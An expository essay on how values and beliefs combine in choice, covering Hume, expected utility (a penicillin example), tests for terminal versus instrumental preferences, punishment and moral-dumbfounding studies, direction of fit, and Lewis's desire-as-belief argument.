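# Separating values from beliefs, and how to treat preferences built on errors

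## How values and beliefs combine to produce a choice

People act on their values (what they care about) and their beliefs (what they take to be true), including beliefs about what their actions will bring about. Someone who drinks a glass of petrol because she thinks it is gin wants gin, but is wrong about what is in the glass. An observer who went only by what she drank would get her values wrong and conclude that she wanted petrol.

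Cases like this raise two questions, and philosophers, economists and researchers who infer an agent's goals from its behaviour have all faced at least one of them. The first is whether anyone can work out a person's values from what she does and says when some of her beliefs may be false. The second is how much weight a preference deserves once it is clear that it rests on a mistake. A friend who sees the glass of petrol has to decide whether to respect the person's wish to drink it, go by what she would have wanted had she known, or consider only the deeper wish behind it. The answer is easy with petrol, but much harder when the mistake concerns a medical treatment or a law, and when the person would dispute that it is a mistake.

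### Hume on unreasonable passions

The usual starting point is *Of the influencing motives of the will*, in which the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume gives separate roles to reason and passion (his word for what we would now call emotions and desires). The prospect of pleasure or pain from an object makes a person want it or want to avoid it. Reasoning then traces the object's causes and effects, and the person comes to want or avoid those too. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debts, and without that desire the arithmetic would not move him to act. A person who cared about neither a cause nor its effect would have no interest in learning that one produces the other.

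Given this division, Hume thinks a passion can be called unreasonable in only two senses. A person may hope for, fear or grieve over something that does not exist, or he may choose means that will not achieve his end because he misjudges what causes what. Even then, he writes, "'tis not the passion, properly speaking, which is unreasonable, but the judgment".

Elijah Millgram (1995) sets out Hume's argument that reason can neither oppose nor endorse a passion. The first step is that a passion does not represent anything. A man who is angry is simply in a certain state, much as he is when he is thirsty or more than five feet tall. Only something that represents the world can be true or false, and reason deals only with truth and falsity. The first step is open to doubt, since a desire for a pear does seem to be about the pear. But a belief plainly does represent the world, so when a passion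 depends on a false belief, at least the belief is wrong.

Hume also appeals to what happens when someone discovers the mistake. He may long for a fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent, but the longing stops once he is convinced that it does not. He likewise becomes indifferent to an action he wills purely as a means once he learns that it will not produce the effect. The fruit does not exactly fit the two senses as he words them, because it exists and merely lacks the taste. Later in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume speaks more broadly of a person who supposes "a pain or pleasure to lie in an object" that does not produce it, which covers the fruit.

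Hume places everything else outside reason's reach, including a preference for the destruction of the whole world over a scratched finger. According to *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some interpreters think he holds that reason requires people to take the known means to their ends, and others think he holds that reason requires nothing of action. Hume never explicitly says which. On both readings, when a passion rests on a mistaken judgement, the judgement is at fault rather than the passion.

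### Putting numbers on wants and beliefs

Decision theorists, who study the reasoning behind choices, make a similar division and express it in numbers. They call anyone or anything that chooses an "agent". A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental preference is a preference for something because the agent believes it leads to something else she wants.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, illustrates the difference with a trip to buy chocolate. You pocket the car keys in order to open the car, in order to drive to the supermarket, where there is chocolate. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, and the keys come out of the pocket again. One piece of news undoes every preference in the chain except the one for chocolate, which you now satisfy by ordering a chocolate pizza.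 (Many wants are harder to sort than these.)

We need to assign numbers to beliefs because people act on chances as well as certainties. *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality* (Sinhababu 2011) mentions a gamble that costs $1 and gives a 1 per cent chance of $500. The gambler does not believe that she will win, so paying the dollar would seem foolish if we looked only at her outright beliefs, yet the gamble is worth $5 on average. Her choice depends on her credence, which is her degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Her credence in winning is 0.01.

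A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. *Decision Theory* (2015), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains how to find these numbers by asking about lotteries. Suppose you are choosing a holiday, and you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can assign 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff. If you would be equally happy with Bangkok or with a lottery ticket that gives you a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok gets 0.75. The endpoints are arbitrary. If they were 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok would get 4 and your preferences would be the same. This is also why nobody can compare your 0.75 with someone else's without further assumptions.

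The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence that the action leads to it:

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* ranges over the possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the agent's credence that *o* will occur if she does *a*, and U(o) is the utility of *o*. The agent calculates this sum for every available action and picks the action with the highest total. U represents her values and P represents her beliefs.

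Outcomes have utility, and actions have expected utility. Yudkowsky thinks people lose track of this distinction because English uses one word for both. A man whose sister is ill might say that he wants her to survive and that he wants her to have penicillin. The statements sound alike, but he wants her to have penicillin only because he expects it to help her survive.

This account is an idealisation. Decision theorists mostly offer expected utility as a standard for rational choice, not as a description of what people do, and even as a standard it has critics. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists four problems: infinite value, goods that may not be comparable, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Some philosophers also doubt that beliefs and desires alone determine what a person chooses. The formula is still the clearest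 way to see how a false belief can change a person's choice without changing their values.

### The penicillin case

In Yudkowsky's worked example, your sister has flesh-eating pneumonia and you must decide whether to give her penicillin. There are two outcomes. She lives, with utility 1, or she dies, with utility 0. Your credence that she lives is 0.9 if you give the drug and 0.3 if you do not. So:

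EU(give) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

EU(withhold) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

You give her the drug. Suppose you then come to believe, falsely, that penicillin makes the illness worse and that her chance of surviving with it is only 0.1. The expected utility of giving the drug falls to 0.1, while the expected utility of withholding it stays at 0.3. You therefore withhold it, and you would fight to keep anyone else from giving it to her. You still assign a utility of 1 to her survival and 0 to her death. Yudkowsky describes a similar reversal, in which someone believes that penicillin causes pneumonia, but he gives no figures, so the 0.1 here is an added illustration.

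Your refusal is an error-based preference, one that an agent has only because of a false belief and would drop if someone corrected the belief. Not every false belief produces such a preference. You will give the penicillin as long as you think her chance of surviving with it is above 0.3, so you can substantially underestimate the drug's effectiveness and still make the right choice.

| Credence that she lives with the drug | EU of giving it | EU of withholding it | Choice |
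|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (accurate) | 0.9 | 0.3 | give |
| 0.5 (too low) | 0.5 | 0.3 | give |
| 0.1 (far too low) | 0.1 | 0.3 | withhold |

A bad result doesn't prove that a belief was false. If your sister's true chance of survival is 0.9, she has a one in ten chance of dying even if your belief about her chances is correct and you act on it.

Derek Parfit (2001) separates what it is rational for a person to do, given her beliefs, from what she has reason to do. Someone who jumps into a canal because of a false belief has a motivating reason, which explains why she jumped, but no normative reason, which would count in favour of jumping. Similarly, if a dangerous treatment would save your life but you don't know this, taking it would be irrational given what you believe, even though it is what you have most reason to do.

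The mistaken sibling is in much the same position, and here we can use the formula to calculate how much worse the choice is. With the sibling's own utilities and accurate credences, withholding the drug has an expected utility 0.6 lower than giving it (0.9 − 0.3). This criticism of the refusal relies only on the sibling's own wish that the sister live and the facts about penicillin.

### Mistakes about objects, mistakes about causes, and other failures

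The sibling is wrong about what an action causes, while the person who drinks petrol in one of Sinhababu's examples and Hume, when he longs for the fruit, are wrong about what an object is like. A mistake about an object can look like part of U, because the person seems to assign a high utility to eating *this fruit* and then lower it when he learns how it tastes.

Whether an error about the fruit's taste appears in the probabilities, P, or in the utilities depends on how we describe the outcomes. If the outcome is "I eat this fruit", its utility reflects the error, and correcting the error will look like a change of values. Suppose instead that we split the outcome in two, so that eating a delicious fruit has utility 1 and eating a bland one has utility 0. Going without has utility 0.2, because it saves the trouble of picking. Someone with a credence of 0.9 that the fruit is delicious gets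 an expected utility of 0.9 from eating it, so he eats it. If he first learns that it is almost certainly bland, his credence drops to 0.05. Eating it then has an expected utility of 0.05, which is less than 0.2, so he leaves it on the tree. Correcting the error changes P but none of the three utilities.

The statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 version of expected utility theory has a similar requirement. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Savage's outcomes must be specific in every way that matters to how the agent evaluates them. In its example, lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so "I drink lemonade" is too coarse and "I drink lemonade in hot weather" is closer to what the theory requires. But to describe outcomes finely enough to keep beliefs out of U, we already need to know a fair amount about what the agent cares about.

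Other failures involve no false belief about the world. Sinhababu discusses a case from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard in which Howard, who is in his thirties, needs a course of injections now to live past fifty, but refuses because he has a horror of them. Korsgaard stipulates that he has "not miscalculated or made a mistake". He agrees that a long and happy life is a greater good than avoiding the needles. Howard shows weakness of will because he acts against his own judgement of what is better.

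Howard's case is awkward for anyone who uses the formula both to predict what people do and to say what they rationally should do. If people always do what best satisfies their desires in expectation, and doing so is rational, then nobody can act irrationally. Howard's refusal would just show that he wants to avoid needles more than he wants to grow old.

Sinhababu replies that what is rational depends on the settled strength of a person's desires, while what the person does depends on how strong those desires are at the moment of choice. A vivid image can make a desire much stronger, as when a waiter brings out the dessert tray. Sinhababu's smoker wants to quit more than he wants to smoke, so he keeps away from smoky places, where he knows he would give in. If this is right, U should stand for the settled strengths, and people can fail to do what is rational given U even when all their credences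 are accurate.

Miscalculation is an error in combining credences and utilities into a choice. For example, someone might prefer a risk of 0.1 per cent every year for thirty years to a single risk of 2 per cent, because 0.1 is smaller than 2. He has both figures right but has not worked out that the yearly risk comes to about 3 per cent over thirty years. The border between miscalculation and false belief is blurry here, because he ends up falsely believing that he has chosen the safer option. But repeating the two figures to him will not help, because he already knows them.

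These differences matter for anyone trying to work out what a person wants, because they can produce identical behaviour. Suppose a second patient needs the same injections as Howard but refuses them because she thinks they are poison. If she hears and believes an accurate account of what they do, she will accept them. Howard already knows what they do, so the same account won't change his refusal.

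## Telling what is wanted for its own sake from what is wanted as a means

Howard and the patient who thinks the injections are poison both refuse them, but they would respond differently to the truth. We can test any want by imagining how the person would respond to the truth. Suppose you learned that X does not lead to Y. If you would no longer want X, your wanting it depended on your belief that it leads to Y, which usually means that you wanted X as a means to Y. If you would still want X, then Y was not your only reason for wanting it, and may not have been a reason at all.

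### Asking a voter about prison

A voter wants burglars to get five years in prison and says that long sentences deter burglary. We ask her to suppose that burglars never think about sentences, so the threat of prison deters none of them. If she then stops supporting the five-year sentence, her support depended on deterrence.

But she may still want the five years, because a burglar in a cell can't break into anyone's house. So we ask her to imagine that a new burglar replaces each one who goes to prison, which leaves the number of burglaries the same. She may then say that prison reforms burglars or comforts victims, and we remove those effects in turn. If she still wants the burglar to serve five years when she expects no good to come of it, she probably thinks he deserves it, and punishing burglars looks like a terminal value of hers.

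We should remove her reasons together as well as one at a time. If deterrence and keeping burglars off the streets would each be enough to persuade her, removing only one won't change her answer, and a careless questioner would conclude that she cared about neither. Asking how long a sentence she would want also helps. Suppose she would settle for two years if the sentence deterred no one. Then the other three years depend on her belief about deterrence.

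Her wish for fewer burglaries is also instrumental, since she would probably not mind one that frightened nobody and cost nobody anything. Yudkowsky makes the same point about gun control in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. Someone who wants to ban guns to reduce crime wants less crime for the sake of people's lives and happiness. An opponent of the ban may also want less crime, but value freedom too, either for its own sake or for what it brings. Yudkowsky complains that people who share a value and disagree only about the facts often decide that their opponents are sociopaths.

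We can't prove that the voter wants burglars punished for its own sake, however long we question her, because she may have a further aim that nobody has thought to rule out. Yudkowsky thinks questions of the form "Would you do X if Y?" can often show where our values come from, but he warns that some of them are misleading.

### Conditions, keepsakes and parts

One misleading dilemma is whether to save the sister with pneumonia if saving her would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. Yudkowsky says he would "go off and cry for a while" but would not give her the penicillin. His wish to save her therefore depends on what saving her leads to, but it would be odd to conclude that he wants her to live only as a means to something else.

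The problem with the black hole example is that it adds a disaster, whereas in our questions to the voter we only took away benefits. People will give up something they want for its own sake if keeping it would have bad enough consequences. To find out whether he wants his sister to live for its own sake, we have to keep the Earth's fate the same whether she lives or dies. He would presumably still rather she lived. Yudkowsky's formal model avoids the problem by describing outcomes in full, so that "she recovers and then a black hole swallows the Earth" is a single outcome with its own very low utility.

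Some wants depend on a condition rather than a price. You might love a piece of music but lose all interest in it if it stopped giving you pleasure. The test seems to show that you want the music as a means to pleasure. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that this kind of inference confuses two distinctions:

- Final goods are things we value as ends, while instrumental goods are things we value as means.
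- Intrinsic goods have their goodness in themselves, while extrinsic goods get it from some other source.

If music is good only on the condition that people enjoy it, it is an extrinsic good, but people could still value it as an end. According to Korsgaard, Immanuel Kant and G. E. Moore both kept the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic goods separate from the distinction between ends and means, but they disagreed about whether something can be good as an end because people take an interest in it. She challenges Moore's view.

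One way to tell is to imagine a pill that gives you exactly the same pleasure as listening to music. If you wanted the music only as a means to pleasure, you would have no reason to prefer it to the pill, so feeling that you had missed something would show that you wanted more than pleasure.

Keepsakes raise a similar problem. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) points out that we may value a memento because it connects us to someone we care about, and value that connection for itself. Imagine a woman who treasures a ring because she believes it was her grandmother's. If a jeweller proves that it is a modern copy, she may stop caring about it. She didn't want the ring as a means to anything, yet her attachment depended on a false belief. **An error-based preference is therefore not always an instrumental one.**

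*A Distinction in Value* (1999) describes a traditional view on which we value a thing as an end because of its internal properties, such as its shape and material, and not because of its history. The ring seems to be a counterexample, since a perfect copy would have the same internal properties and she would not want it. A defender of the traditional view could reply that what she values for its own sake is owning something of her grandmother's, and that she was wrong to think the ring was her grandmother's. Either way, we would correct her by telling her where the ring came from, and telling her about its effects would make no difference.

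The test is also hard to apply when a means is part of its end. Suppose you drive across town and play second violin with friends, both in order to have a musical evening. You would happily give up the drive if your friends moved in next door, but you can't give up the playing and keep the evening, because the evening consists of playing. So it makes little sense to ask whether you would still want to play if playing did not lead to a musical evening.

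A voter who says she wants burglars in prison "so that justice is done" may think that the prison term is itself part of justice, even though her wording sounds like a claim about what prison causes. In that case no crime statistics would change her mind, although she would want a prisoner released if she learned that he was innocent.

### Wants that outlive their reasons

A means can also turn into an end. John Stuart Mill observed in *Utilitarianism* that people first want money for what it will buy, and that some come to want it for itself and would rather have it than spend it. He thought something similar happens with virtue. People first value it because it leads to pleasure and protects them from pain, but can come to want it for its own sake, as part of their happiness.

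In 1937, the psychologist Gordon Allport named this process the "functional autonomy" of motives. He argued that adult motives can become independent of whatever first produced them. One of his examples is a former sailor who came to love the sea while earning a living on it. He may now be a rich banker who doesn't need a sailor's wages, but he still longs for the sea.

A want can outlive a false belief in the same way. Suppose a boy grows up disgusted by tomatoes because his parents told him they were poisonous. At thirty he learns that they are harmless and still doesn't want to eat one. The false belief caused his aversion, but the aversion is not an error-based preference, because correcting the belief doesn't remove it. The test is what his aversion depends on now, which may differ from what caused it.

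A want that survives a correction has not necessarily become an end. Yudkowsky describes instrumental values as shortcuts that save us from working out a whole plan every time we act. We normally drop them when they stop being useful, but we may be slow to do so. Someone who has just learned that tomatoes are safe may avoid them for a week out of habit. If he still avoids them ten years later, and has thought about it, it is more plausible that he dislikes them.

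### What changes people's sentences

The test also relies on people to predict how they would react, and they may be wrong. Someone who says she supports a punishment because it deters crime may be sincere but mistaken about her own reasons.

Opinions on the death penalty provide some evidence of this. *Why Do We Punish?* (Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson, 2002) reviews several studies in which people most often said that capital punishment serves to deter. It cites one of these, by Phoebe Ellsworth and Lee Ross (1983), as showing that supporters of deterrence did not change their attitude to capital punishment when given strong evidence that it does not deter.

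In their own experiments, Carlsmith and colleagues changed the facts of a crime and looked at whether the recommended punishment changed too, rather than relying on people's explanations. If people punish to deter, they should be harsher when a crime is hard to detect. If the police catch half of all offenders, a two-year sentence averages one year per crime. If they catch only one in ten, the sentence has to be ten years to produce the same average. Someone who only wants to give offenders what they deserve has no reason to care about the detection rate.

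In the first experiment, 336 Princeton students each read about one crime and rated how severe the punishment should be, from 1 to 7. The researchers varied how blameworthy the crime was. In two versions the offender either embezzled money or dumped toxic waste for profit. In another he always embezzled, but either gave the money to underpaid factory workers overseas or spent it on luxuries and gambling debts. They also varied the need for deterrence, by making the crime easy or hard to detect or by changing how much publicity the sentence would receive.

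| Average recommended severity | Less blameworthy | More blameworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Less need for deterrence | 4.09 | 5.34 |
| More need for deterrence | 4.17 | 5.46 |

Blameworthiness moved the average by about 1.3 points, and the need for deterrence moved it by about 0.1, which was not statistically significant. A second experiment with 329 students had the same result, although the students had clearly noticed the facts about detection. They rated the "hard to detect" crimes at 5.6 out of 7 for difficulty of detection and the "easy" ones at 2.8.

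In the third experiment, 351 students also said what they thought punishment was for. They supported both desert (average rating 5.4) and deterrence (4.7). When advising a company on how to respond to embezzlement, they wanted it to put more resources into preventing future crimes (5.5) than into catching the culprit (4.2). Yet the sentences they gave again depended on how blameworthy the embezzler was, not on how hard the crime was to detect.

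The students may still have wanted to deter crime but had a different theory of how to do so. Someone who believes that harsher sentences always deter more, and that the worst crimes are the most important to deter, will punish by seriousness and ignore detection rates. The second experiment gives this explanation some support. Carlsmith and colleagues asked 96 of the students to sentence the offender again, once as someone concerned only with deterrence and once as someone concerned only with desert. When sentencing for deterrence, the students raised the punishment whatever the facts of the case, to an average of 4.8.

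Their original sentences, however, averaged 3.8, much closer to the 3.7 they gave when thinking only about desert. A simple theory of deterrence also cannot easily explain the version in which the offender always embezzled, since the crime was the same and only his motive changed. *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000) reported two earlier experiments in which people's sentences rose with the seriousness of the offence and did not respond to the likelihood that the offender would commit similar ones, so a belief that the gambler was more likely to reoffend probably doesn't explain the students' sentences. Desert better explains how these participants sentenced individuals, though the students in the 2002 experiments all came from one university and were judging fictional cases.

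Voting for a law may be different. Carlsmith and colleagues suggest, but don't claim to have shown, that people think about deterrence when they consider crime in general and about what the offender deserves when they face a particular one. In *On Justifying Punishment*, Carlsmith (2008) found that people in nationally representative samples support laws based on deterrence in the abstract but reject what those laws lead to. So we should ask the voter our questions twice, once about the law and once about a burglar whose circumstances she knows.

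### Do people accept what we ask them to suppose?

In *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues interviewed 31 students about several stories and tried to rebut the reasons they gave for their moral judgements. In one story, an adult brother and sister, Julie and Mark, have consensual sex once. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. When a student said this was wrong because of the harm it would do, the interviewer pointed out that there was no harm in the story.

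At the start, 20 per cent of the students said what Julie and Mark did was acceptable, and by the end only 32 per cent did. Many of the rest ran out of reasons and said they just knew it was wrong. Haidt called this "moral dumbfounding" and concluded that the judgement comes from a flash of revulsion, with the reasons added afterwards. If he is right, the students' disapproval did not depend on a belief about harm, even though many of them cited harm.

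Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 (not believable at all) to 100. The students found it believable that the pair would keep the secret (83 on average), but not that the relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for the pair or those close to them (20).

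Royzman and colleagues then interviewed another 28 students much as Haidt's team had. Twenty-one disapproved, and none of the 19 who heard the argument that no harm had occurred changed their minds. Fifteen agreed at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong, so they looked dumbfounded. Yet all 21 expected bad consequences. When the interviewers asked about the inconsistency, most said they had felt pressured to set the harm aside, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if there were none.

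The third study looked for people who really had no reason to disapprove. Of 53 students, 14 both accepted that Julie and Mark had done no harm and thought that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Ten of the 14 had already said that the pair did nothing wrong. Interviews with the other four produced four different responses:

- One changed her verdict.
- One gave up the principle that only harm makes breaking a norm wrong.
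- One explained that he had been reporting what society thinks and did not disapprove himself.
- One admitted the inconsistency and kept his verdict anyway.

Royzman and colleagues count this as one dumbfounded person in 53, which is statistically indistinguishable from none. That figure makes dumbfounding look rarer than the evidence warrants, because only the four people who disapproved without a supporting reason could have been dumbfounded, and four is too few to estimate how common it is in that group. The believability ratings are more persuasive, because they show that someone told to suppose there is no harm may still not believe it.

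Alternatively, the students may have expected harm because they already disapproved. Royzman and colleagues accept that this may be true of many of them, but reply that such students still had a reason they sincerely believed. *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020) objects to Royzman's team excluding everyone who endorsed a reason, since a person can endorse a reason that played no part in their judgement.

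Our voter, too, may agree for the sake of argument that prison deters nobody while still thinking there is a 70% chance that it does, so her support may still depend on deterrence. We should therefore ask how likely she thinks deterrence is, as well as what she would want without it. But if she believes in deterrence only because she already wants burglars punished, she may respond even to good evidence against it by looking for another reason to punish them.

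## Whether values can stand apart from beliefs at all

A voter who believes punishment deters crime only because she already wants burglars punished has let a desire shape a belief. Some philosophers think a belief can also produce a desire without help from any desire the person already had. If they are right, correcting someone's beliefs may change what she wants for its own sake, as well as the means she chooses.

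When we call values and beliefs separate, we might mean only that they do different jobs when a person acts. We might also mean that they are independent, so that someone with any given beliefs could have any values. The philosopher David Lewis held this stronger view, writing in 1996 that "any values can go with any credences".

### Direction of fit

Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), imagined a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical, but they have different purposes. If butter is on the man's list and he has picked up margarine, he should exchange it for butter. If the detective has written "butter" when the man bought margarine, the detective should correct his notes.

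Philosophers call this difference "direction of fit". A belief is like the detective's notes, which we should change if they don't match the world, while a desire is like the shopping list, which gives us a reason to change the world to match it.

Michael Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, uses direction of fit to argue that nobody acts without a desire. Someone who acts for a reason has a goal, and having a goal means being in a state that the world has to match. A state of that kind is a desire. Smith explains direction of fit by what beliefs and desires tend to do. If you believe that the kitchen window is shut and then see that it is open, you lose the belief. But if you want the window shut, you still want it shut after seeing it open, and you are inclined to close it.

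Real beliefs and desires don't always fit this pattern. A mother may keep believing her son is innocent after watching a film of him robbing the bank, and a man may stop wanting to be a dancer when he sees how badly he dances. Smith can reply that he is describing tendencies, which have exceptions. But even if every belief and desire behaved as he describes, we would still need a reason to think that a single state can't function as both.

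Smith's reason is that such a state would have to do contradictory things. When you saw the open window, the state would have to disappear, as a belief does, and also persist, as a desire does. Philosophy lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare contain a good reply. Someone who believes that racism is wrong wants there to be less racism, not for racism to stop being wrong. So one state could fit the world in one respect (racism is wrong) and move her to change it in another (there is too much racism), with no contradiction. According to the notes, this leaves Smith with an argument from simplicity: if ordinary beliefs and desires already explain what people do, we don't need a third kind of state.

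Humeans can also point to people who have the belief without the desire. A depressed woman may still believe that she ought to visit her father but have no desire to go. Smith grants that she is irrational, but her case is certainly possible, and it is easier to describe if the belief and the desire are two separate states.

### Can a belief create a desire?

Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), accepts that whenever someone acts on purpose, we can truthfully say that she wanted to, but he denies that the want always explains the action. Some desires, such as hunger, come over us. Others are "motivated", meaning we arrive at them for a reason, as when someone finds nothing appetising in the fridge and decides she wants to go shopping.

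A Humean can easily explain the fridge case, since the desire to shop comes from hunger together with a belief about where to find food. Prudence is harder to explain. Suppose you believe you will live in Rome next year and will need Italian. You don't need it now and you don't enjoy learning languages, but you sign up for lessons. On Nagel's view, your belief about your future needs can be enough to move you. Adding that you "wanted to provide for your future" only restates that the belief moved you.

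Sinhababu, who defends the Humean theory, holds that reasoning can change a person's desires only if one of its premises is a desire. He would therefore look for a desire you had from the start. You presumably already cared how your life would go next year, and you used your belief about Rome to work out what that required.

The Humean account and Nagel's both fit what you did. They differ over a woman who is certain that she will need Italian but doesn't care at all. A Humean can say that she lacks a desire and has made no mistake in her reasoning, while Nagel thinks she is failing to respond to a reason she has. They disagree about how to criticise her, so we can't settle the question by watching what she does.

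Smith's argument does not refute Nagel either. Even if every action requires a desire, a belief might have produced that desire. Philip Pettit objected in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987) that Smith had not highlighted the central issue between the two sides, and that Smith's arguments would not settle it in the Humeans' favour.

John McDowell goes further than Nagel. In *Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?* (1978), he argues that a virtuous person's view of a situation can be enough, without a separate desire, to explain why she acts. Imagine two guests at a party notice a third who is shy and miserable, and only one goes over to talk to him. A Humean would say they believe the same things but only one of them wants to help. On McDowell's view, they do not see the situation in quite the same way.

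The Humean can offer a con man as a counterexample. He may understand the shy guest better than anyone else in the room, know exactly how miserable the guest is, and use this to sell him a worthless watch. It is hard to name a fact about the guest that the con man has missed. McDowell could answer that the con man has missed the fact that the misery is a reason to help. But if our only evidence for this is that the con man isn't moved to help, a Humean can just as well say that he lacks the desire.

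The disagreement still matters to anyone who hopes to correct him. If he is callous because he lacks a desire, he may remain so however much we tell him about the guest. If McDowell is right, seeing the situation properly would change him, although getting him to see it might take a moral education and not just more information.

### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

Lewis tried to settle part of the dispute with mathematics. In *Desire as Belief* (1988) and *Desire as Belief II* (1996), he considers the view that to want something is to believe that it is good. On this view, the strength of a rational person's desire for A should always equal her credence that A is good:

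V(A) = C(A is good)

Here V(A) is how desirable she finds A, on a scale from 0 to 1, and C is her credence. Lewis's first proof against this equation was long, and he later called it "needlessly complicated". The 1996 version has fewer steps:

1. Suppose the equation holds for every rational person, both before and after she learns something new.
2. Learning that A is true does not change how desirable she finds A. To judge A's desirability, she already averages over the different ways A might come true, weighting each by how likely it is if A is true. Finding out that A *is* true leaves those weights as they were.
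3. Once she has learned A, her credence that A is good becomes C(A is good | A), her earlier credence that A is good on the supposition that A is true. By the equation, her desire for A must now equal this.
4. Her desire has not changed, so C(A is good | A) must equal C(A is good). In other words, whether A is true must be no evidence about whether A is good.
5. But for many rational people it *is* evidence, and those for whom it isn't can usually learn something that makes it so. The equation therefore can't hold for everyone after everything they might learn.

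Suppose you are wondering whether your friend Ann will take a job in Oslo, and whether it would be good if she did. You give each of the four combinations a credence of 1/4. Then a well-informed colleague rules out the combination in which she takes the job and it is good that she does. Later you learn that she is taking it.

| | At first | After the colleague's remark | After you learn that she takes it |
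|---|---|---|---|
| She takes it, and that is good | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| She takes it, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| She turns it down, but taking it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| She turns it down, and taking it would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Total credence that taking it is good | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |

After the colleague's remark, your credence that taking the job is good is 1/3, so by the equation your desire for her to take it is also 1/3. When you learn that she is taking it, your credence falls to 0, so your desire must also fall to 0. But according to step 2, this news should not change your desire.

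The main replies each give up a different assumption. Huw Price, in *Defending Desire-as-Belief* (1989), changes the equation so that the desire for A matches C(A is good | A), the credence that A is good on the supposition that A is true. After the colleague's remark this is already 0, and it stays at 0 when you learn that Ann is taking the job, so the conflict disappears. The change is natural, since we usually judge a prospect by what it would be like if it happened. However, if the same outcomes count as good for everyone, Price's equation requires all rational people to value fully described outcomes alike, and a Humean will ask why they must.

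In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) reject the assumption that "A is good" is the same proposition whoever is thinking about it. If it means "I approve of A", the words may express a different proposition when your state of mind changes, and your credence in the new proposition may match your new desire. Lewis had considered this reply and found it "too easy", because we can almost always find a proposition with the right credence if we can choose a new one each time.

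Hájek and Pettit answer that some familiar theories of ethics already work this way. On one such theory, the right act is the one that does the most good according to the agent's own expectations, so what is right depends on her credences. They also discuss a well-known difficulty with the "I approve" reading. If I call something good and you deny it, each of us is only reporting an attitude, and we don't seem to disagree about any fact. They think we could still disagree about something if we both assumed that people like us would approve of the same things unless one of us had gone wrong. But a belief that I approve of something is a belief about my own attitudes, so a Humean could accept that it comes with a desire.

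In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) offer defenders of the equation a choice. The first option is to deny that facts and values must be correlated as step 5 requires. Bradley and List describe each possible world by its plain facts (Ann takes the job) and its evaluative facts (what is good), and suppose that a person's credence in any combination is the product of her credences in the two parts. Learning a plain fact then never changes her opinion of what is good, and the equation survives. The colleague's remark about Ann is not a plain fact, because it links a fact to a value.

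The other option is to accept such correlations and give up step 2. If Ann's taking the job is evidence about whether taking it is good, it makes sense that you want it less once you learn she is taking it. Bradley and List compare this to a decathlete who is poor at sprinting and good at the high jump. She would rather athletic ability depended mainly on jumping. If she learned she would do well in the sprint after all, she might prefer the opposite.

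They think the equation is least objectionable when we apply it only to fully described outcomes. In the penicillin case, a false belief about the drug lowers your credence that *giving it* is good, but not your credence that your sister's recovery is good.

In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) argues that neither Humeans nor their opponents need Lewis's equation. He proposes that a rational person desires a thing in proportion to its expected goodness. Like expected utility, expected goodness depends on both the odds and the stakes, so you might have a much stronger desire for an operation that may save your life than for a throat sweet that will almost certainly do you some good. Broome thinks both sides should accept this proposal, because a Humean can take "goodness" to measure what the person cares about, while an anti-Humean can take it to be something she has beliefs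 about.

Some philosophers reject Lewis's proof. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues that it depends on an assumption that Lewis's own principles show to be false. He says critics generally accept the proof, though, and dispute how much follows from it. Even if the proof is sound, it rules out only a strict equality between desires and a fixed set of beliefs. Nagel could accept it and still hold that beliefs produce desires. Lewis claimed to be defending Hume against only "one sort of opponent".

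### Preferences as expectations

Some neuroscientists merge desires and beliefs in another way. In their theory, called predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts signals from the senses and tries to reduce any mismatch. It can revise the prediction, as in perception, or move the body until the prediction comes true, which is called active inference. On this account, a hungry person eats because her brain predicts that she is well fed, and eating makes the prediction true.

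A preference then looks like a kind of prior expectation that a creature has before it sees any evidence. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, by Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, quotes Karl Friston and colleagues, who wrote in 2015 that preferred outcomes are simply those "one expects, a priori, to be realized through behavior".

An obvious objection is that a creature trying to avoid prediction errors should sit in a dark room, where nothing surprising happens. Defenders of the theory reply that the creature also expects to have a full stomach, so its prediction error grows as it gets hungry, and it has to leave the room to find food. For this to work, the brain must give the expectation of a full stomach so much weight that the evidence of hunger doesn't revise it.

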